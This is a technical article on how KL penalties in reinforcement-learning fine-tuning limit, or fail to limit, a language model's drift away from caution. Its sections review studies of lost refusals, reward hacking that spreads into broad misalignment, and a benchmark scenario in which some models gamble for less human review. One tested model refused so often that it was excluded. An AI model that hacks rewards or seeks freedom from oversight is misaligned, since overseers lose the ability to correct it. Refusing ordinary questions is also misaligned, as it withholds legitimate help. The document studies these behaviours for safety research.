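Practitioners watch the KL during training, and Lambert notes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. A small KL is much weaker evidence that the model is still cautious. KL is an average, so a dangerous change on a few prompts barely moves it. The reference model may also give some probability to behaviour that its developers would never accept. And the usual way of computing the penalty doesn't always act to reduce the logged KL.

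### Rare behaviour in an average

Suppose the starting model complies with a harmful request 0.1 percent of the time, and training raises this to 5 percent. The KL on that prompt is

0.05 × ln(0.05/0.001) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.999) ≈ 0.196 − 0.048 = 0.148 nats

Compliance is now fifty times as common. If this happens on one training prompt in a hundred and nothing else changes, the average KL rises by only about 0.0015 nats. Ordinary drift of 0.01 nats per token adds 10 nats over a 1,000-token response, which is more than 6,000 times as much.

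Harmless changes can produce a far larger KL than dangerous ones. Suppose the starting model opens its refusals with "Sorry" 99 percent of the time and "I'm" 1 percent of the time, and training swaps the two probabilities. The KL is 4.5 nats, thirty times that of the first example, although the model refuses just as often as before.

The penalty therefore only weakly discourages the dangerous change. With a β of 0.04, the best policy complies 5 percent of the time if complying earns just 0.16 more reward than refusing.

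A small KL limits the loss of caution if the developer measures it on harmful requests. The two-answer formula gives the lowest KL at which compliance can reach a given rate, and other changes, such as new wording, can only increase the KL. If the KL on harmful requests is 0.01 nats, the compliance rate can be at most about 0.8 percent. But if 0.01 nats is the average over all training prompts and 1 percent of them are harmful, the KL on the harmful ones could be as high as 1 nat, which allows a compliance rate of 22 percent. If the training data contains no harmful requests, the training KL doesn't directly limit the compliance rate on them.

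### The direction of the KL

The usual KL averages over the policy's own responses, so a response that the policy no longer gives has no weight. Suppose the reference model answers a hard question with "I don't know" 5 percent of the time, and the policy never does. Then KL(policy || reference) can be as small as ln(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats. The forward KL, KL(reference || policy), averages over the reference model's responses instead, and it is infinite here because "I don't know" has zero probability under the policy.

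| Change from reference to policy | KL(policy \|\| reference) | KL(reference \|\| policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous response rises from 0.1% to 5% | 0.148 | 0.046 |
| Cautious response falls from 5% to one in a million | 0.051 | 0.492 |
| Cautious response falls from 5% to zero | 0.051 | infinite |

Neither direction of KL is better for every kind of caution. Forward KL is more sensitive to the loss of an occasional cautious response, but less sensitive to the growth of a rare dangerous one. It becomes infinite if the cautious response's probability falls to zero, but this offers less protection than it seems to, because a language model rarely gives any response zero probability. If the probability falls to one in a million, the cautious response has practically disappeared, yet forward KL is only half a nat.

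Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested whether changing the direction of KL helps a model keep what it could already do. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries, using questions from the Bird dataset, then tested it on Bird, on a second query dataset called Spider, and on mathematics. They tried both directions of KL and also Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two models with their average.

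Some of their scores count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. These scores fall when a model abandons approaches that used to work. The mathematics column averages six tests that allow 8 to 64 attempts.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
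| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Usual KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

With the usual penalty, the model kept more variety on Bird than with no penalty, but it lost more of its mathematical ability. With forward KL, it lost none of that ability. The usual penalty isn't consistently harmful, though. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, its average score over several attempts was 68.0 percent with the usual penalty, 67.7 percent with plain GRPO and 70.4 percent with forward KL.

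These runs differed in more than the direction of the KL. For forward KL, the researchers set aside questions that the starting model usually answered correctly and trained the policy to keep giving that model's correct answers. The usual penalty covered all the questions and followed GRPO's standard implementation. If that implementation used GRPO's usual estimator, its average gradient was that of a forward KL at each token. Rehearsing old correct answers may therefore explain more of the benefit than the direction does.

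In another test, Li and colleagues built a model that wrote queries in five styles. After training with the usual KL penalty, it mostly wrote in one style, while forward KL preserved more of the variety. They attribute the collapse to the usual penalty, which they say tends to favor one kind of answer. But the best policy under that penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the starting model, so the collapse could only happen if rewards differed or training was imperfect.

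A small difference in accuracy would be enough for one style to dominate. Suppose the five styles start out equally common and one of them is correct 5 percentage points more often. With a β of 0.01, the best policy under the usual KL uses that style 97 percent of the time and each of the others 0.7 percent. Under forward KL, it uses that style 85 percent of the time and each of the others 3.8 percent. The direction of the KL matters here, but so does the small β. Shah and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by GX-Chen and others that also concludes variety depends mainly on the penalty's strength and on how rewards compare with the reference probabilities.

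None of these tests measures caution, but a developer who used rehearsal to protect refusals might not need a large set of examples. In one version that used Jensen–Shannon divergence, Li and colleagues rehearsed only 692 of their 8,958 questions, and the model still solved 87.2 percent of Spider problems within 16 attempts.

### A reference that only imitates a trusted agent

A reference model trained to predict human text only approximates the people whose judgement the developer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping a policy close to such a model can permit behaviour that a trusted person would avoid.

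Part of the problem is that a policy can be close in KL to an imitator, and the imitator close to a person, while the policy is far from the person. Suppose a trusted person never deletes a safety log, while the imitator does so 0.5 percent of the time. KL(person || imitator) is 0.005 nats, so the imitation is very good. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from it but infinite KL from the person. Training an imitator makes KL(person || imitator) small, but this doesn't limit KL(policy || person).

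The more serious problem arises in new situations, where the imitator has no examples of what the person would do. A careful imitator should then give some probability to many actions, including some the person would never choose. Reinforcement learning can pick whichever of these earns the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this under idealised assumptions:

- The imitator considers every computable way of predicting the sequence of actions and observations. It starts by favouring short programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. This ideal is known as Solomonoff induction.
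- Trusted people choose the first actions, and the imitator learns from them by Bayes' rule.
- The agent then acts to maximise a utility U, between 0 and 1, that some program can compute.
- An event E happens for the first time.

Choose any utility v below the best that the agent could expect according to the imitator's own predictions. Then there is a policy whose expected utility exceeds v and for which

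KL(policy || imitator) < [ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) ] / ln 2

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The KL covers all the agent's remaining actions.

The proof takes any program that predicts the person well and adds an instruction to act so as to score above v once E has happened. Since E had never happened before, the modified program fits the past as well as the original, and its weight is lower only because it is longer. The imitator must therefore assign the switch some probability, and a policy that makes the switch adds to its KL from the imitator only once. If the added instruction takes 50 bits, the total KL is bounded by 72 nats for the rest of the agent's lifetime.

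More training data doesn't remove the problem. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it or that it would be harmful. Harm depends on a separate premise that near-maximal reward requires something dangerous, such as an agent taking control of its own reward. Real language models are also far from ideal Bayesian imitators.

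### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, that had been trained only to predict text. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. Each chat ended after 256 tokens.

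The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent found a good strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They instead built a policy whose total KL from Mixtral couldn't exceed a set limit of 10 or 20 nats per chat, and the 20-nat limit is only 0.08 nats per token.

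With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used much of its KL budget on the first few replies. After that, staying silent added little KL, because Mixtral predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. Teachers with 10 nats did the same with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose Mixtral's own teaching as better in 89 percent of comparisons with the 20-nat teachers and 85 percent with the 10-nat ones.

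With a KL of 10 nats from the reference, a policy can always produce a pattern that the reference produces once in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps ignoring the student. They did not measure this, but their judgement is plausible. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of the people who wrote the training text than from Mixtral's.

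The researchers also ran longer chats with the same total KL. Silence was at least as common in them, although the KL per token was lower. A low KL per token is therefore little reassurance if the policy can make one high-KL choice early and then add little KL by following it. The same may happen when a model opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sure".

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows reinforcement learning amplifying a simple behaviour that the reference policy didn't rule out, but not that high-reward policies are generally simple, which the theorem also requires. The researchers also discarded one of their four 10-nat runs because it had earned much less reward than the others.

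### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it. They rank the candidate models by posterior weight, which combines a model's prior weight with how well it explains the person's past actions. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

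For example, if two models remain, one might assign 90 percent to stopping and 10 percent to continuing, and the other 70 and 30 percent. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it stops with a 70 percent chance and continues with a 10 percent chance. The remaining 20 percent is the chance that it asks a human for help.

If the true model of the person is among the remaining models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting the KL from the imitator also limits the KL from the person. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model always remains, provided α is smaller than δ times its prior weight.

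The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to stop and ask. In theory it asks less and less, since the cubes of the probabilities of asking add up to a finite total over unlimited time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest that several models used together might approximate it, but are reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic. The method could also keep an agent from finding better solutions than people do.

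### Rewards with extreme outliers

Even a perfectly trustworthy reference model wouldn't remove the problem if the reward had extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true utility plus an error. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

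Suppose the reward for a reference model's response exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses and average 2,000. A policy that produces them in 1 percent of its responses raises its average reward by about 20, at a KL of 0.08 nats. A policy that produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses also raises its average by about 20, but at a KL of only 0.00015 nats. If these rewards come from errors, the responses are no better than before.

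Kwa and colleagues think an adaptive controller with a KL target would probably fail too. Such a controller controls only the average KL, so if the reward error is unbounded, a policy gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

The outlook is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. If there is also no upper limit on possible utility, the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, so lowering β would be a good idea. But independence is a strong assumption. Gao and colleagues found that true reward eventually fell as the policy drifted, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that study depended on the quality of the response.

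The researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. If 1 percent of responses had used the best sequence found, KL would have risen by about 13 nats and average reward by less than 0.03. The search couldn't cover every sequence, but the catastrophic case seems unlikely for these models. It can't arise with pass-or-fail rewards, because they are bounded.

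### Three ways to estimate KL

Trainers can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate KL by averaging a score over sampled ones. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discusses the three scores now in common use. With r for the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, they are

k1 = −ln r

k2 = (ln r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

In the example where compliance rises from 0.1 to 5 percent, the true KL is 0.148 nats and the scores are:

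| Estimator | When the policy complies | When it refuses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 3.91 | −0.050 | 0.148 |
| k2 | 7.65 | 0.001 | 0.384 |
| k3 | 2.93 | 0.001 | 0.148 |

Both k1 and k3 equal the true KL on average. k3 is never negative and is usually less noisy than k1, which is why GRPO uses it. k2 is biased, though the bias is small when the two models are close.

No estimator helps much if the sample misses the behaviour. Eight responses from this policy have a 66 percent chance of containing no compliance, in which case k1 gives −0.05 nats and k3 gives 0.001. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the simple estimate is very noisy and can be negative, and proposes using Rao–Blackwellization, a standard technique that replaces part of the sampling with an exact average. A trainer can compute the KL over the whole vocabulary at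 each position, so a shift from "Sorry" to "Sure" at the first token shows up even if no sampled response begins with "Sure". At later positions, the estimate still depends on which responses the policy produced.

### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

Changing a policy affects its KL by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response appears. When the penalty is in the loss, training software differentiates the KL estimate on responses already sampled from the policy, which captures only the change in log-ratios.

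That is why k1 in the loss adds only noise, and why k3 there acts like a forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that k2, unlike k3, has the wrong value but the right gradient on average. In the harmful-request example, the correct gradient pushes the log-odds of complying down with a strength of 0.188β. On average, k2 gives the same push, k3 gives 0.049β, and k1 gives none.

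You can infer little about a KL estimate's gradient from its value. k3 is k1 plus the term r − 1, which averages to zero. Multiplying that term by any number λ leaves the estimate's average unchanged but multiplies its average gradient by λ. Two runs could therefore log the same KL even if one applied a strong penalty and the other applied none.

The error seems to matter most when the policy is far from its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a β of 0.001. The runs with k3 and with the correct gradient reached similar rewards at the same KL, probably because the two gradients point in nearly the same direction when KL is small. They then trained the same model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising KL alone. The correct gradient reduced the KL steadily, while k3 made little progress. Long runs with a weak penalty may be closer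 to the second case.

*A Comedy of Estimators*, by Shah and colleagues, suggests putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss when responses are fresh, so that training captures both effects. With a β of 0.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, every version with a correct average gradient scored higher than k3 in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) instead recommends k2 in the loss, after finding k3 unstable in language models that write by gradually refining a whole passage.

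A model that scores higher hasn't necessarily kept more of its old responses. Shah and colleagues found that runs with the k1 estimator in the reward scored higher than runs with the k3 estimator in the loss, but the k3 runs had a lower forward KL from the original model. Forward KL could be more relevant than the score to whether a model keeps an occasional cautious response.

The correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* captures the second effect within the loss. It multiplies k3 by w, the ratio between the current policy's and the sampling policy's probabilities. Even when w equals 1, it changes with the policy, so differentiating it supplies the missing part:

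gradient of (w · k3) = w · [ k3 + (1 − r) ] · gradient of ln π = w · ln(π/π_ref) · gradient of ln π

The terms in r cancel, leaving the correct gradient for the usual KL at each token, though not a token's effect on later ones.

The correction also weakens the penalty's push to restore caution that the policy has lost. Suppose again that "I don't know" has fallen from 5 percent to one in a million. On average, uncorrected k3 pushes its log-odds back up with a strength of 0.05 times β, compared with about 0.00001 times β after the correction. But nearly all of the uncorrected push comes from the rare cases when the policy says "I don't know". The policy has a 90 percent chance of never saying it in 100,000 responses to that question, so neither version is a dependable way to recover a response that has almost disappeared.

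### What a run should log

In addition to logging the training penalty, a developer who cares about caution should measure KL from the starting model on separate sets of harmful requests, questions the model can't answer reliably, and choices between safe options and gambles. The penalty log alone is not enough, especially when the reference model is reset during training, because the drifts from each successive reference don't add up to the total drift from the starting model.

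| Measurement | Responses to score | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| KL(policy \|\| current reference) | new ones from the policy | drift since the last reset |
| KL(policy \|\| starting model) | new ones from the policy | dangerous responses becoming common |
| KL(starting model \|\| policy) | stored ones from the starting model | cautious responses disappearing |

The last measurement takes little compute, because the developer can save the starting model's responses and their log-probabilities once and then score them with each new checkpoint. The estimate is the plain average of ln(starting probability / policy probability) over those responses. Applying k3 to them as if the policy had written them would be a mistake. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens the policy did not generate, the result is still non-negative but no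 longer estimates either KL.

The log should report KL separately for each set of prompts and include the prompts with the highest KL, since an average over all prompts would again hide a rare failure. Small samples also make the estimate noisy. With 300 responses to requests like the one in the first example, k1 would estimate the KL of 0.148 nats with a standard error of about 0.05. Counting the responses that comply would give a clearer answer, since about 15 of the 300 would do so, compared with an expected 0.3 from the starting model. Counting also distinguishes a lost refusal from a reworded one, which KL can't do.

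## Does reward training carry a model away from caution in practice?

Testing a model's behaviour before and after training gives more direct evidence about its caution than KL does. In two studies of reward training on mathematics and code, most changes were small. Other researchers found larger losses of caution after supervised training on reasoning, and broad misalignment after training with a reward that the model could exploit. None of these studies compares KL schedules in reinforcement learning.

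### Fifteen measures before and after training

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with four Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that already had alignment training. They trained each model on competition mathematics and, separately, on programming, once with RLVR and once with supervised fine-tuning. They compared each trained model with its starting model on 15 measures, including refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, hallucination, sycophancy and power-seeking. Averaging across the two tasks gave 60 comparisons for each method.

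| Result | RLVR | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in either direction | 1.53 points | 4.96 points |
| Equivalent to the start, within 5 points | 47 | 32 |
| Shifted | 3 | 18 |
| Too uncertain to classify | 10 | 10 |

Under supervised training, 28 measures rose and 30 fell, and the researchers judged the changes about equally harmful and beneficial overall. All three shifts under RLVR occurred in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It resisted more jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it answered more questions in a hallucination test, and its hallucination rate rose sharply. The clearest loss of caution under RLVR was therefore that the model declined to answer less often, although its starting scores on the three measures were unusual.

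The 5-point margin is wide for rare behaviour. A model could go from complying with 0.1 percent of harmful requests to 5 percent, a change of 4.9 points, and still be within the margin.

Tests during training showed that the supervised models often kept drifting. One Qwen model's instruction-following score had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the last. The RLVR models mostly stayed close to their starting scores.

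Elcock and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' internal activations were for contrasting examples of seven concepts. Supervised training shrank several of these gaps, including the one for refusal, while RLVR largely preserved them. Across checkpoints, changes in the refusal gap had a correlation of 0.81 with changes in actual refusals. These results make it less likely that the RLVR models looked stable only because the behavioural tests were too coarse to detect a change.

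### The penalty in those runs

The RLVR runs penalized KL divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model, with a β of 0.005. The reward was 1 for a correct mathematics answer and the fraction of tests passed for a program. Training lasted 150 steps on mathematics and 200 on code. At 2,048 responses per step, the mathematics runs used about 307,000 responses, roughly 6 percent as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

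No RLVR run had a β of zero, so the study doesn't show what removing the penalty does. But the penalty was weak. Before GRPO's rescaling, the largest possible gain in reward could offset 200 nats of KL, or about 0.2 nats per token in a response of the maximum length. An equally long training run without the penalty might have had a similar result, though this is a guess.

The researchers did vary the penalty in supervised fine-tuning, using two models of 3 billion parameters and a more detailed set of 112 comparisons.

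| β in supervised training | Average shift | Comparisons that shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the drift and undid some improvements along with the losses. Even so, the researchers concluded that penalised supervised training preserved alignment less well than RLVR, even though RLVR's penalty coefficient was a hundred times smaller. The penalty alone probably doesn't explain, then, why the RLVR models changed so little. This fits RL's Razor, the claim that training on a model's own responses favours solutions close to the starting model.

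The comparison isn't entirely fair to supervised training, which used a learning rate two to four times higher and more than twice as many steps. Each combination of model, method and task also had only one run, so we can't tell how much the results would vary by chance.

### Refusals after training with a weaker penalty

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested only responses to harmful or provocative prompts. The researchers compared six RLVR models, and two models trained by supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, with the model each was trained from. The reward for the RLVR models was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the models the researchers trained themselves, β was 0.0001 at 7 billion parameters and 0.001 at 32 billion. They stopped training early and don't report the number of steps.

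Across 1,418 prompts per model, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 points after RLVR and rose by about 25 points after supervised training. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety. The results look less reassuring when the starting models are separated:

| Starting model | RLVR task | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.1% |
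| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |

The average harmful rate fell only because of a specialised mathematics model that gave harmful responses to most of the prompts at the start. The three runs that began from instruction-tuned models, which had more refusals to lose, all ended with a higher harmful rate. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate on the largest of the five test sets rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent, an increase of nearly four standard errors. These increases are much smaller than those under supervised training, but they suggest that the models lost some of their tendency to refuse.

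That model also improved little in training, from 13.3 to 16.7 percent of AIME problems solved, or one more problem out of 30. The two supervised models started from the same checkpoint and reached 53 and 60 percent. Training that improves a model less may also disturb it less, so the comparison doesn't show how much RLVR would disturb a model for the same gain in ability.

The paper's theory uses the formula for the best policy under a fixed KL penalty. Let s be the probability that a given line of reasoning leads to a safe response, g the probability that it leads to a correct one, and w = exp(g/β). For each prompt,

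change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the reference model's responses. If safety is independent of correctness, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

This is true of the ideal policy. A mathematics reward is the same for every response to a harmful request, so the formula predicts no change in those responses. But learning mathematics can still alter refusals through shared parameters, which is the most plausible way for mathematics training to weaken them.

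The independence assumption also fails for abstention. The earlier model says "I don't know" 90 percent of the time and is right in a fifth of its guesses, but with a β of 0.0001, the best policy almost never abstains. The paper's worst-case limit on the change in safety is the square root of a divergence called χ². Here that limit is 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

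### Refusals lost through reasoning data

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use "reasoning-induced misalignment" for cases where better reasoning makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics problems with written solutions. The training was supervised, so the models had no reward to maximise.

The harmful response rate rose by about 5 points on average after training on GSM8K, but by only about 1 point after training on simple arithmetic. To check whether the wording of the GSM8K problems caused the increase, Yan and colleagues trained the models to copy text from those problems without solving them, and the harmful response rate barely changed.

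The style of reasoning also affected the harmful rate. When the researchers added shortcuts to the solutions, such as confirming a first answer without checking it, the rate rose in all eight models, by 0.3 to 36 points. When they removed the shortcuts, it fell in five. A reward for correct final answers could reinforce such shortcuts whenever they produce one, but these experiments don't test that.

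Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, found a loss of caution in only some of the models they fine-tuned on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. The harmful response rate rose from 10.0 to 20.3 percent in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 13.3 to 25.3 percent in the 7-billion-parameter version. The 14-billion-parameter version, a Gemma model and a Ministral model didn't show the same pattern.

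A simple classifier could still use the two affected models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98 percent accuracy, but a second classifier could no longer predict whether the models would refuse. Zhu and colleagues infer that the models still detected harm but had stopped acting on it.

They then penalised movement along the internal direction that separates refusing from complying. This penalty restored safety in both models and preserved their scores on reasoning tests. Unlike a KL penalty, it targets refusal directly, but the developer has to decide in advance which behaviour to protect.

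Many reward training recipes, including NVIDIA's long runs, begin with a model that has already been trained on written reasoning. If that earlier training weakens the model's refusals, the KL penalty will help preserve the weakened refusals.

Reward training might also weaken refusals if it leads a model to reason for longer. When Yan and colleagues switched on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, its harmful response rate rose from 7.6 to 23.1 percent without any change to its weights.

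### When the reward can be exploited

The studies of RLVR on mathematics and code provide little evidence about rewards that a model can cheat. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied such rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* and found that a model which learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks became misaligned in other ways too. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute followed this up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and released their code and model checkpoints.

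*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes another open replication, in which reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking again led to broad misalignment. The researchers tried two ways to prevent the broad misalignment. In the first, they used a system prompt during training to tell the model that hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. In the second, they first trained the model on synthetic documents that presented hacking as a way for developers to find and fix vulnerabilities. The model endorsed this view when asked, but it still became broadly misaligned after the same reinforcement learning.

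Both models learned to hack, so the amount of hacking isn't enough to predict how far the damage spreads. A weak KL penalty would do little to prevent the hacking. Suppose a starting model exploits a faulty test once in 1,000 attempts, and the exploit earns a reward of 1 where honest attempts earn 0. With the β of 0.005 that Elcock and colleagues used, the penalty for always using the exploit would be only 0.035. Keeping the exploit below 1 percent of attempts would take a β of about 0.43, which would make it much harder for the model to learn anything useful.

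### Are newer models less averse to risk?

None of these experiments measures whether a model prefers safe options to gambles. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) does, but it compares released models instead of checkpoints from one training run.

In one test, models chose between a coin flip for 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent between the two. On their scale, about 9.5 is risk-neutral and lower numbers mean more caution. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the figure rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The figures for the smaller versions changed less regularly but also ended near neutral.

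Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly settle such questions by calculating each option's expected value and picking the higher one. They had two other models classify the written explanations for 13,538 choices that went against expected value and for a sample of choices that followed it. Most of the older models had calculated the expected value correctly but chose against it because of details in the scenario. The newer models more often ignored the scenario. Among GPT choices that followed expected value, the share whose explanations didn't engage with the scenario at all rose from 35 percent in the older generation to 93 percent in the newer one.

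In one scenario, an AI system can accept a rule that lets it make a fixed share of its decisions without human review, or gamble on a rule that allows either 80 or 10 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 percent because the gamble averages 45. Claude Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 percent, explaining that human oversight catches its errors and that it shouldn't try to maximise its autonomy.

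Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 realistic scenarios, so the trend isn't inevitable. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. Its refusals may not reflect a considered aversion to risk, because in the autonomy scenario it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first.

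Even the more risk-neutral models aren't neutral at all stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles with an expected value of $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8 percent of that value for a guaranteed payout.

In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a series of gambles and told them to maximise their points. The newer models gambled more, mainly because they gave less extra weight to losses and had a stronger general tendency to accept gambles with possible gains. The researchers' separate measure of risk aversion didn't change significantly, so a model that takes more gambles isn't necessarily less risk-averse. The instruction to maximise points may also have encouraged gambling.

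### Why model generations can't isolate the KL schedule

A KL schedule affects how far a policy moves from its starting model within a training run. GPT-4.1 wasn't the starting model for GPT-5.6 in any run that these studies examine, so the difference between them doesn't measure local or cumulative drift. Successive models can also differ in size, pretraining data, rewards and safety training. Mikaelson and colleagues leave open which kind of training, if any, is responsible for the difference.

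Reward training could plausibly make a model less cautious, because a model that earns rewards for working out numerical answers may learn to treat every question with numbers as a calculation. But this could happen under any KL schedule that lets the model learn mathematics well. A developer could test whether reward training is involved by giving a model the same lotteries just before and just after its reinforcement learning stage. Testing whether the schedule matters would take several runs from the same checkpoint with different schedules.

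### Training a model to be risk-averse

Such runs would need a risk-averse model to start from. Dhoot and colleagues make one through character training. They wrote short "constitutions" of eight to 13 statements in the first person, such as a statement that extra money and computing power quickly lose their value to the model. The constitutions also specify a utility function for a gain or loss of x dollars:

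u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

With this function, each further $100 adds about 37 percent as much utility as the previous $100. The model should choose the option with the highest average utility.

The researchers trained the preference into the weights using two copies of the same model. The student wrote responses to 960 open-ended situations involving uncertainty. The teacher had the constitution in its prompt, and training reduced the KL between the student and the teacher on the student's responses. The objective was essentially a KL penalty with a cautious reference and no reward. After 500 steps, the student no longer needed the constitution in its prompt.

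The researchers trained two Gemma and two Qwen models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. The Gemma students nearly matched their teachers on choices between lotteries, although the training had excluded menus of options with stated probabilities. Their risk aversion carried over strongly to GPU hours and more weakly to lives saved and money for a user. The weaker transfer to money is partly intended, because the constitution tells the model to follow a user's own attitude to risk.

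The Qwen students learned less from the training overall, but the best of them handled unfamiliar formats well, such as making the choice through a tool or reading "likely" instead of a number. They chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on lottery questions. The 90 and 95 percent figures are for the best of 12 constitutions, so they overstate how well the method works. On Gemma, direct training did as well or better.

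As a side effect, the training also made all four models favor immediate rewards more, and it left the larger Gemma student too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion. General knowledge scores barely changed.

Dhoot and colleagues don't follow character training with reward training, so their results don't show how durable the risk aversion is. The risk aversion is in an adapter, and some training software obtains the reference model by switching the adapter off. If a developer added reward training by continuing to train the same adapter, the reference would be the model from before character training, and the KL penalty would pull the policy away from risk aversion. Merging the adapter into the weights first avoids this.

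A developer could also make the training objective averse to risk. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, used RLHF to reduce toxic and negative text from GPT-2 and GPT-J. Their method gradually concentrates on the responses with the worst rewards instead of averaging over all of them, and it keeps the adaptive KL controller from Ziegler and colleagues. In the $40 question, the coin flip has the higher average payout but pays nothing half the time, so an objective that counted only the worst half of outcomes would favour the sure money. Chaudhary and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained this way makes safer choices between lotteries.

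### An experiment that would separate the schedules

None of the work described here trains a risk-averse model further on expected reward under different KL schedules. Such an experiment would keep the starting model and reward fixed and vary only the schedule.

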